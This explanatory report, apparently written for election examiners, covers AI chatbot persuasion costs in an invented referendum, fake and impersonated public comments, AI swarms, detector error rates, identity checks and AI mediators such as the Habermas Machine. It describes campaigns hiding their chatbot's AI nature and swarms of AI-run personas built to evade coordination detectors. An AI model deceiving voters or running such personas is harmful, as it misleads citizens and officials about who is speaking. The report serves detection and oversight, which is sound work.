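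In two experiments with 10,417 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as human-made videos did. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. Two used advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the third used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

| Way of recruiting | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
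|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues assumed that 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting supporter to get from one column to the next. In their first experiment, support for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower college fees was about 13 points higher straight after the conversation and about 5 points higher roughly a month later. For comparison, they estimated that unskippable YouTube ads cost about $100 per persuaded voter.

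At those prices, 100,000 switches would cost the Yes campaign between $4.8 million and $7.4 million with a chatbot and $10 million with video. Large campaigns could afford either. But the chatbot price applies only until the campaign runs out of willing people to recruit, which happens quickly. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot. If all 5 million voters in the invented referendum saw the same advertisement and responded at that rate, the campaign would get about 44,000 conversations and 2,200 persuaded voters.

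The limits are similar in the United States. Chen and colleagues estimate that talking to all 110,000 or so active American users of Prolific would gain a campaign 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would gain 57,000. One month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, without anyone having to agree to a conversation.

The researchers counted anyone who moved from opposition or indifference to support as a "persuaded voter", so some of these voters may not have switched sides. If all of them had been undecided, each would close the gap by one vote instead of two, and the chatbot campaign would cost twice as much.

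Reach also varies much more than persuasiveness. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the most widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message will therefore usually persuade more people than a brilliant one if far more people see it. In the invented referendum, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the 2,200 votes to 4,400, but a free place on the front page of a popular website might multiply the original 2,200 by 50.

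Counting views can exaggerate reach as well. During the 2016 US presidential election, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In a 2023 article in Nature Communications, the political scientist Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts they could have seen. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and that exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for the candidate the campaign favoured. Posts from American news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. An examiner who hears that a chatbot held a million conversations therefore also needs to know how many different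 people took part, and how many of them had been planning to vote the other way.

### The assumptions behind the prices

Chen and colleagues' finding that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements depends on a deliberate choice of assumptions. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life, where viewers look away or leave the room. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, the estimate least favourable to advertising, and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. They describe the exercise as setting bounds. Making the chatbot look as competitive as possible was a cautious choice for a paper about the risks of chatbots.

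Other assumptions reverse the result:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | about $340 to $530 |

The last row probably discounts the chatbot's effect too much, because somebody who types replies is paying at least some attention, while a person can ignore a video. But some discount is right, since Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people who came through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta. Nobody has measured how large the discount should be.

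On the same question about college fees, the newer models in the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with about 13 in 2025. If the same share of the effect lasts, the cost per persuaded voter falls to between $31 and $47, but the number of people willing to talk stays the same.

### How voters react to AI campaigners

People might refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot because it is a machine. To test this, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026). Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that opposed their view and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would contact them and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

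The participants then answered questions on scales of 1 to 7. The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from chance.

| Question | AI instead of human: US | AI instead of human: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
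| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Good effects expected | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Bad opinion of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People disliked AI outreach and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected an especially strong reaction to AI that openly tries to persuade, but they did not find one. In Britain, using AI and openly trying to persuade had a smaller combined negative effect on several questions than their separate effects would suggest. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were also relatively more willing to talk to an AI than to a human, so chatbots might reach some people whom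 canvassers never do.

The participants already take surveys for money, and they were reacting to an imagined conversation. Their average willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, far higher than one would guess from the 0.9% who responded to the Meta advertisement. The study is better evidence about the difference between human and AI outreach than about how many voters would reply to either.

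Campaigns have a reason to hide their use of AI because it can damage their reputation, but hiding it would not make the chatbot more persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it told people it was an AI or another human participant. A campaign that conceals its chatbot would therefore be deceiving voters mainly to protect its image, and an examiner should count that as process harm even if no votes changed.

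### Why sceptics expect little effect

Campaigns have found it hard to change votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Contacting voters long before election day had an effect when measured immediately, but it faded before the vote. Randomised experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential race did find that advertisements had a small effect.

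A sceptic can then apply the middle expert estimate to the chatbot. If only 14% of its effect carries over outside a survey, it would switch one opponent in 71 instead of one in 10. The Yes campaign would then need to talk to 7.1 million opponents on the eve of the vote, but there are only 2.6 million.

Both campaigns can use chatbots. Suppose the Yes campaign reaches a million No voters at the last moment and wins over 100,000, while the No campaign reaches 500,000 Yes voters and wins over 50,000. The net gain is 50,000, half of what the draft needs. If both campaigns reach a million, the gain is zero. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI conversations may displace other persuasion. In the 2026 experiment on college fees, talking to a chatbot added only 6.8 points compared with watching a campaign video.

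This argument is strong for candidate elections, where voters have party loyalties and have heard most of the arguments, but weaker for referendums. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, which fits the large shifts in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs. The argument that opposing campaigns cancel each other out also works only if both sides campaign on a similar scale. A government that controls the timetable can leave its opponents only a few weeks to prepare.

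### Why others worry

The reach problem largely disappears if voters go to a chatbot on their own. About half of American adults already use one. In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 12% said they would use it for information on how to vote (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

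Other surveys found lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October were asking chatbots for election information, including 11% of those under 50 and 4% of older people. Of those users, 76% asked where candidates stand, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote. The wording explains part of the difference, since Pew asked about current use and AP-NORC included plans. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports on a May survey by the polling firm Change Research in which 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for friends, family or colleagues.

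If voters in the invented referendum behaved like these Americans, and 52% of the chatbot users started as No voters, the number who could switch on the eve of the vote would be:

| Voters who consult a chatbot | No voters among them | Switches at 1 in 25 | Switches at 1 in 10 | Switches at 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 208,000 | 8,000 | 21,000 | 52,000 |
| 15% | 390,000 | 16,000 | 39,000 | 98,000 |
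| 21% | 546,000 | 22,000 | 55,000 | 137,000 |

Only the bottom right-hand figure exceeds 100,000, and it assumes that every one of these chatbots argues for the draft as hard as it can, which general-purpose chatbots mostly don't do. A realistic slant, such as describing one clause more warmly than another, would move far fewer people. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, warned that even weak biases could matter if enough people rely on the same few systems, because the biases would all push in the same direction and no campaign would have to recruit anyone. A weak bias could be enough in a closer vote. If the draft trailed by 10,000 votes, 5,000 people switching sides would produce a tie.

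NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. It said it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it had detailed information on the sitting senator's record and much less on the challenger's, so Johnson got a fuller picture of the senator, even though no one intended to favour either candidate. In a referendum, a government that publishes hundreds of pages in favour of its draft could gain the same advantage over a small opposition group. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that chatbots may instead reinforce what users already think, leaving them more confident without having learned much. In that case, fewer people would switch sides, though turnout might rise.

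Unequal access to good models is the other concern. Suppose each campaign talks to 500,000 of the other side's voters on the eve of the vote, Yes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and No with Grok 4, the strongest and weakest models in the second 2026 experiment. At the average effects measured there, Yes wins over 93,500 people and loses 59,000, for a net gain of 34,500. If the No campaign has no chatbot, Yes gains 93,500, nearly enough for a tie. On these figures, having no chatbot puts a campaign much further behind than having the weaker one. Cheap open models therefore reduce the danger, as long as both sides have the money and time to attract users.

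A campaign is therefore unlikely, at least for now, to overturn a four-point lead with a chatbot that it must recruit voters to use. It is harder to rule out that a slant in the assistants people already use could do so, because those assistants already reach voters and neither campaign controls what they say.

### The data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the number of different voters who had a real conversation, broken down by how they had intended to vote and by date. Campaigns and AI companies hold most of this in their logs. Totals would be enough for the calculation, so the companies would not need to publish what anyone typed.

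The persuasive effect outside a paid survey is also unknown, and offering a chatbot to a random half of the electorate would not reveal it. If 1% accepted and the chatbot changed the votes of 10% of those, the two halves would differ by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take about 3.9 million people in each group, more than the whole country can supply. Researchers would need far fewer people if they waited until someone opened the chat and then randomly gave them either the persuasive version or a neutral one. Detecting a 10-point effect would then take about 400 people in each group, and a 4-point effect about 2,500. The researchers would ask everyone after the vote how they had voted, and could vary the date of the conversation to learn how quickly the effect fades in the last few days before the vote.

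Examiners need to know which general-purpose assistants voters used and what those assistants told them. They could ask each assistant the same 200 questions about the draft every week of the campaign and keep the answers. They could also survey voters, asking whether they had consulted an assistant about the referendum and how they had intended to vote beforehand.

An examiner who lacks most of this can still calculate the most votes a chatbot could have switched. Suppose the draft wins by 50.4% to 49.6%, a margin of 40,000 votes, so 20,000 switches would account for the result. Suppose also that the logs show the Yes chatbot talked to 60,000 people who had planned to vote No. Even if it persuaded one in four, the effect didn't fade, and the other side didn't respond, it switched only 15,000 votes, so those conversations alone did not decide the result. If it talked to 600,000 such people,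 the maximum rises to 150,000, and the examiner has to find out how persuasive the chatbot was.

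## Finding fake participants and manufactured agreement

Fake participants are meant to make an idea look popular, so unlike a campaign chatbot, they don't have to give each voter a reason to change their mind. In the invented referendum, the electoral register stops fake people from voting. The government's consultation had no comparable safeguard, and the online argument over the draft has none either.

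### How false agreement works

People judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it. This is often reasonable, because agreement between independent people is good evidence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If ten people, each independently right 60% of the time, all tell an undecided voter that the draft lets the president dissolve parliament, the voter can be about 98% sure. If one operator runs all ten accounts, the voter should be at most 60% sure. The operator has raised the voter's confidence by creating a false belief about who is speaking, without offering a better argument. On Noggle's trickery theory this is manipulation, even if the voter reasons well and the claim is true.

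Officials who read thousands of similar submissions make the same inference, so a fake campaign can aim at them and ignore the public altogether.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, describes how fake accounts could manufacture agreement on social media. The accounts would like each other's posts and spread one view in communities that rarely agree, until the view seemed to have support across political divides. The researchers expect people to be swayed more by what their peers seem to think than by the evidence. They say the risk depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and they ran no experiment to measure it. The Russian accounts of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions, but people ran them, and Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that come with human operators.

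### Why older detectors miss AI swarms

An AI swarm is a set of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt towards a shared aim. Older detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, such as hundreds that post the same sentence in the same minute. Each of the five features in Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm makes it harder to detect this way.

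| Feature | What the accounts do | Problem for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity and memory | Keep a name, a life story and a record of past conversations | The accounts don't look new or empty |
| Coordination with variety | Pursue one aim in different tones and words | There is no copied text to match |
| Real-time adaptation | Change tactics in response to replies, likes and platform rules | Last month's warning signs may be gone |
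| Little human oversight | Run day and night, perhaps thousands for one operator | There are few staff to make mistakes or leak |
| Several platforms at once | Spread the campaign over many sites | Each company sees only part of it |

Newer detectors could look for groups of accounts whose opinions drift together over time. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to respond by training swarms to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

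Most of this is still projection. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. They separate four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct many invented personas, each with its own identity.
3. AI agents change messages and targets in response to the audience, with less supervision.
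4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work among themselves.

The documented campaigns they cite seem to belong at the lower levels. In one state-backed operation, for example, the use of AI coincided with an increase in articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. They call the fourth level speculative and expect mixed campaigns first, in which AI supplies the drafts and real people with established accounts pick, edit and post them. Such a campaign has few fake participants to find, even though it only appears spontaneous.

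### Comments from people who never wrote them

Public consultations already face the simpler problem of people submitting comments under someone else's name. Southern California's air regulator received more than 20,000 emails before a vote in June 2025 on rules to phase down gas heaters. Its board, which usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, rejected the rules 7 to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a newspaper investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaign software. A public affairs consultant had used CiviClick to organise the opposition.

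Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action against any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, so nobody can say that the emails decided the vote. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, of whom about 4% would have had to respond. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that he denied using AI in this campaign. Staff found several messages that came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written.

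Takemura describes similar complaints elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on comments against air-quality rules said they had never sent them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that supported a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them.

A larger case occurred in Washington State in February 2026, when the legislature was considering a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million. Residents there can register online as "pro" or "con" before a committee hearing. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) reported more than 100,000 sign-ins against the tax and fewer than 10,000 for it or "other". One of the bill's sponsors, a senator, was listed as an opponent. According to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman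 among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026), a group that supports the tax confirmed more than 100 impersonations and counted 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing alone. In Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), the chair of the House finance committee wrote that there were potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries.

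Japan's case is closest in size to the invented consultation. Its draft energy plan drew 41,421 comments. The legal scholar Masaki (2025), in *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題*, cites press reports that people on social media shared AI-written texts and competed over how many they could send. According to *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), a summary of a Sankei News report, the economy ministry found that 46 people had sent 3,940 of the comments, an average of 86 each, and believed they had used AI. All 46 were real people, and together they sent 9.5% of the comments.

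The evidence of AI use is weaker than the headlines suggest. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) says only that the Washington campaign "appears" to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. A simple script without AI could also submit 20,000 names. Impersonation is easier to prove than AI authorship. It is also more serious, because it takes away citizens' control over what they seem to have said.

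### Checking the participants

An examiner should start with who could submit, because this is easy to find out and shows how much fraud was possible. Washington's form asked for a name and address, but apparently nobody checked them. It also had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the sign-in records, points out that commercial services that pay people to solve these puzzles charge $1 to $3 per 1,000 forms. At that price, 100,000 false sign-ins would cost $100 to $300.

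The server's logs may show whether submissions came from home connections or from a data centre, so the examiner should ask the government to preserve them at once. Japanese officials considered refusing repeated texts from one internet address and leaving repeat email addresses out of the count. But a family or a university may share one internet address, and an attacker can rent thousands of them. Weak checks on the submission form show that cheating was easy, but they aren't evidence that anyone cheated.

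Examiners can also check when submissions arrived and which accounts or addresses they shared. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that many duplicate names in Washington appeared within seconds of each other, which suggests automation. The tax's supporters had looked for fraud only among its opponents. The blogger ran the same tests on both sides, as any examiner should, and found an odd cluster among the supporters too. Between 1 and 6 a.m. on 20 February, 934 "pro" sign-ins arrived, about 190 an hour, and 807 of the names never appeared in the daytime.

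The blogger's calculations also show how easily such a test can mislead. Random draws from the full list of supporters suggested that about 86% of the night-time names should also appear in the daytime records, but only 13.6% did. However, a real person who signs in only once, at 2 a.m., would not appear in the daytime records. The opponents' night-time names also fell far short of their benchmark (21% to 25%, against 90% to 94%), which suggests that the benchmark was wrong. The blogger also expected about 60 repeated names among the 934 and found none, but conceded that this means little if the names came from a pool of 200,000 to 300,000. A state of about eight million people could supply a pool that large.

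After removing the suspicious names, the blogger still counted about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters, and concluded that fraud had not created the margin. That count includes any name that appears at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., so it would include names an impersonator submitted during the day. The night-time cluster is a good reason to ask for the server logs, but it doesn't identify anyone as fake. Real movements also produce sudden bursts, for example when a union emails its members and thousands respond within the hour. A swarm can avoid producing a burst by spreading its submissions over a fortnight.

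The examiner can then look for near-duplicate arguments. Copied text used to be easy to find. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for ACUS, which advises US federal agencies on procedure, describes a consultation in which only about 6% of the comments were unique. AI can now reword one letter 10,000 times, so the examiner has to compare the arguments in the submissions. If 800 submissions make the same four points in the same order and all cite an article that isn't in the draft under consultation, they probably have a common source.

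That source may be respectable. Charities and churches have long given supporters model letters, and any mistakes in them get copied too. Signs of AI writing are even less useful for finding fakes. Global Research's *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?* (2025), by a firm that analyses consultations, lists long dashes and excessive quotation marks as signs of ChatGPT, and expects them to become harder to spot. These signs also flag real citizens who wanted help with their writing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official bill analysis, notes that AI has made it easier for people to take part by helping them draft comments.

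Contacting a random sample of the people named as submitters is a direct way to check whether they sent the comments. The Southern California regulator tried this with 172 people. Only five answered: two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about them. The other 167 could all have been genuine or all fake, so the true share of fake comments among the 172 was anywhere from 2% to 99%, and the 60% found among those who answered is not a reliable estimate. The regulator rightly drew no firm conclusion.

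The response rate matters more than the size of the sample. Suppose the examiner in the invented referendum contacts 400 people, 240 answer and 12 of those deny writing. That is 5% of those who answered. The share of fakes among all 400 would be 3% if every silent person were genuine, and 43% if every one were fake. Letters, phone calls and reminders would narrow that range far more than another 400 emails. The examiner should also take contact details from an official register where the law allows it, because a swarm that supplied its own email address can reply that it did write. Some denials will come from real people who have forgotten writing, or who ticked a box on a campaign's website without realising that it would send a letter in their name.

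The final comparison is with a poll of a random sample of the public. Washington later held a vote on the same tax, so we can see how well each measure did.

| Measure | Date | For the tax | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of 500 residents | November 2025 | 61% | Just over 25% |
| House hearing sign-ins | February 2026 | Under 10,000, including "other" | Over 100,000 |
| Poll of 800 likely voters for a taxpayers' group | May 2026 | 21% | 67% |
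| Vote on repealing the tax | November 2026 | 58% | 42% |

The first poll comes from DHM Research's *Are Washingtonians Finally Ready for a State Income Tax?*, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Guess Who Supports a Millionaires Tax in Washington State?* reports that it had a margin of error of 4.4 points and no sponsor. The second appears in The Center Square's *Poll Finds 67% Of Washington Voters OPPOSE New Income Tax*. Support for the tax differs by 40 points between the two polls, so an examiner who has only one should carefully check who paid for it, whom it reached and how it worded the question.

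The ballot's wording may also have affected the vote. The ballot carried a warning that repeal would mean cuts to education and healthcare, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California nixed a billionaire tax* (2026). Kara Krnacik, who wrote up the DHM poll, had found that voters were much more likely to support the tax when they saw that warning.

A gap between a consultation and a poll isn't evidence of fraud. Even if all the sign-ins against the tax were genuine, they would represent little more than 1% of the state's population, and a majority could easily still support the tax. KUOW notes that sign-ins are a better guide to how well interest groups can organise than to what the public thinks. A consultation that matches a poll isn't proven honest either, since a successful swarm would have changed the opinions that the poll measures.

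### What a flag can justify

Software can combine the signs of fakery into a score and flag suspicious submissions. Suppose 5% of the 40,000 submissions in the invented consultation are fake, and a detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 3% of the genuine submissions. It would flag 1,600 of the 2,000 fakes and miss 400. It would also flag 1,140 of the 38,000 genuine submissions. These would make up 42% of the 2,740 flagged submissions, because genuine submissions far outnumber fakes.

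The meaning of a flag therefore depends on how common fakes are, which is exactly what the examiner doesn't know at the start.

| Share of submissions that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real citizens flagged | Chance that a flagged submission is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 320 | 1,188 | 21% |
| 5% | 1,600 | 1,140 | 58% |
| 30% | 9,600 | 840 | 92% |

The detector's accuracy is the same in every row. A company could truthfully advertise a detector as "97% accurate on real people" even if four in five of its flags are wrong.

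The total number of flags is more informative than any single one. With known error rates, the examiner can estimate the overall share of fakes:

*share of fakes = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)*

Here the detector flags 2,740 submissions, or 6.85%, so the estimated share of fakes is (6.85 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 5%. This estimate is sensitive to the 3% false-flag rate. If the detector really flags 5% of genuine submissions, the estimate falls to 2.5%, and if it flags 1%, the estimate rises to 7.4%. Schroeder and colleagues propose detectors for swarms but give no error rates for them, and rates measured on last year's fakes would probably understate a detector's errors on this year's.

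Detectors can also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Suppose all 6,000 requests for a limit on presidential terms are genuine, but many follow a campaign group's model letter, so the detector flags 900 of them and only 240 of the other 32,000 genuine submissions. If officials delete everything flagged, the term limit's share of the consultation falls from 15% to 13.7%. The drop is small, but 900 citizens have lost their say because they joined a campaign. People who use AI to write in a second language could be excluded in the same way.

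A flag is therefore a good reason to check further, by contacting the person or comparing the submission with others, but it doesn't justify deleting the submission or calling its author a bot. A failure to reply doesn't justify that either. If officials wrote to all 2,740 and 60% of the real people answered, 456 real citizens would not have replied. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can be used to discredit people. Some US agencies are nevertheless considering systems that would screen out comments AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

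The examiner can often avoid judging individuals by asking whether the fakes could have changed the result. If all 2,000 fakes had asked for the term limit, 4,000 of the 38,000 real participants (10.5%) would still have wanted it, so the fakes can't account for all of the demand. If a proposal appeared in only 1,800 submissions, every one of them could be fake, so the government should find other evidence of support before it puts the proposal in the draft.

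### Identity checks and their costs

Collecting better information at the start would make much of this detection unnecessary. Chris Schmitz, a researcher interviewed by Stokel-Walker, suggests letting every citizen "say one thing". In Japan, that rule would have cut the 3,940 comments to 46. The rule requires a way to tell people apart, and the simplest is to ask for an identity document or a state-issued login.

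Such a check could easily do more harm than the fakes. If it stopped all 2,000 fakes in the invented consultation but discouraged 10% of the real participants, it would exclude 3,800 citizens. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that fingerprint or face checks create privacy risks and that thieves can hijack verified accounts. People who criticise a government may also have good reason not to give it their names, particularly in a consultation on a constitution, where the body collecting the names may be the one whose powers are in question.

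Proof-of-personhood schemes try to confirm that a participant is one real person without revealing which one. In a typical design, an office checks each person once and issues a digital credential. The person's device uses the credential to compute a code for each consultation. The code is always the same within one consultation but different in any other, so the website can refuse a second submission but can't track someone from one consultation to the next. With suitable cryptography, even the office that issued the credential can't match the code to a name.

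The scheme still depends on an honest issuer, since an office that invents citizens can give them valid credentials. People can sell or lend their credentials, and those without documents are excluded unless the office accepts other evidence, such as a community worker's word. The scheme also doesn't stop a real person from pasting in text from a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues favour verified but anonymous posting, with periodic rechecks against hijacking. They expect this to make mass manipulation harder but not to stop it entirely.

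Milder checks are less burdensome. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes specialists who suggest asking for a postcode or a question about the person's stake in the issue. These checks deter careless fakers, but a swarm can look up a postcode. In the same article, a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, worries that AI comments make all comments less credible, and that the guardrails agencies add in response will discourage real people.

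Planning Magazine reports that California's bill SB 1159 would make clear that "person" and "member of the public" do not include AI systems, and would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. The governor approved an amended version on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). A legal definition can settle whether an autonomous program has a right to be heard, but officials still have to work out which comments came from one. A letter written entirely by a chatbot at a citizen's request, then signed by that citizen, is a harder case.

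How strictly a government should check for fake participants depends on how it will use the submissions. A consultation that collects ideas can stay open and anonymous, because an argument that the draft lacks a term limit is equally good whoever sent it. But if officials want to say that 15% of the public asked for something, they need to accept only one submission per verified person or, better, poll a random sample. The poll is better because even a consultation with no fake submissions includes only people who chose to write.

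## Checking the AI that summarises or mediates public discussion

A consultation with 40,000 real participants can still mislead the people who write the constitution, because they read a summary instead of every submission. In the invented referendum, the AI that sorted the submissions left out the requests for a term limit.

Besides sorting opinions, AI can act as a mediator that reads what the members of a group think and writes statements meant to win wide agreement. AI agents can also join a discussion in place of people who have no time for it. In all three roles, the system and whoever runs it gain some control over what the public appears to want.

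### The case for using AI

Deliberation, in which people weigh reasons together before deciding, takes time, rooms and trained staff. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, while open comment periods take in thousands of people who never hear one another. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites evidence that people who deliberate learn more, move towards moderate positions and more readily accept decisions they did not want. It argues that AI could let tens of thousands of people deliberate together by prompting them to reflect, summarising their contributions, translating between languages and keeping the discussion civil. Each extra participant would then require computing power instead of a facilitator's time. The paper argues that AI should help citizens think and speak, but leave the judgements to them.

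*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of American rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates reworked them through repeated consultation. Medical staff and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The paper also draws on James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of combining equal say, mass participation and careful discussion. A national election offers the first two, while a citizens' assembly offers equal say and careful discussion, but to very few people.

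Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can improve a discussion without taking sides. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word each message. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, though neither changed their position on the policy.

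### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and other colleagues described it in the journal Science, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in six steps:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
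2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. It compares the drafts two at a time, and a draft that beats every other one wins. If the rankings form a Condorcet cycle, larger victories count for more than narrow ones.
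5. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine uses the critiques to draft new statements, the participants rank those, and they finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

When the researchers tested parts of the system separately, the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 raised people's approval of the statements the most. The election also gives the reward model a kind of agenda-setting power, because participants can rank only the drafts that get through. Suppose three of the five participants would prefer draft X to draft Y. If the model wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers Y, Y wins the simulated vote by 3 to 2, and the group may never see X. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views.

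The trials had 5,734 participants, who found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those from people acting as mediators. A little over 56% preferred the AI's version, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). This lead is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, but the AI took seconds and the human mediators several minutes. Groups were also less divided after mediation, whereas Tessler's 2024 article reports no such change when people only read each other's opinions.

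A mediator that brings people together could be pulling them towards its own position. The researchers tested for this and found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and how people's views moved. They also found that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. These results are reassuring for groups of five who never spoke to each other directly, but they may not hold when a government asks an ordinary chatbot to do the same job. The reward model was small and already dated, yet it predicted people's preferences better than a large general-purpose model because the team had trained it on participants' own rankings.

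Some critics object to AI mediators aiming for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may work against people's freedom to argue. In constitution drafting, such a system could produce a statement so vague that everyone can sign it. Supporters and opponents of a term limit could all endorse "the president should be accountable to the people", and the drafters would then decide what it means.

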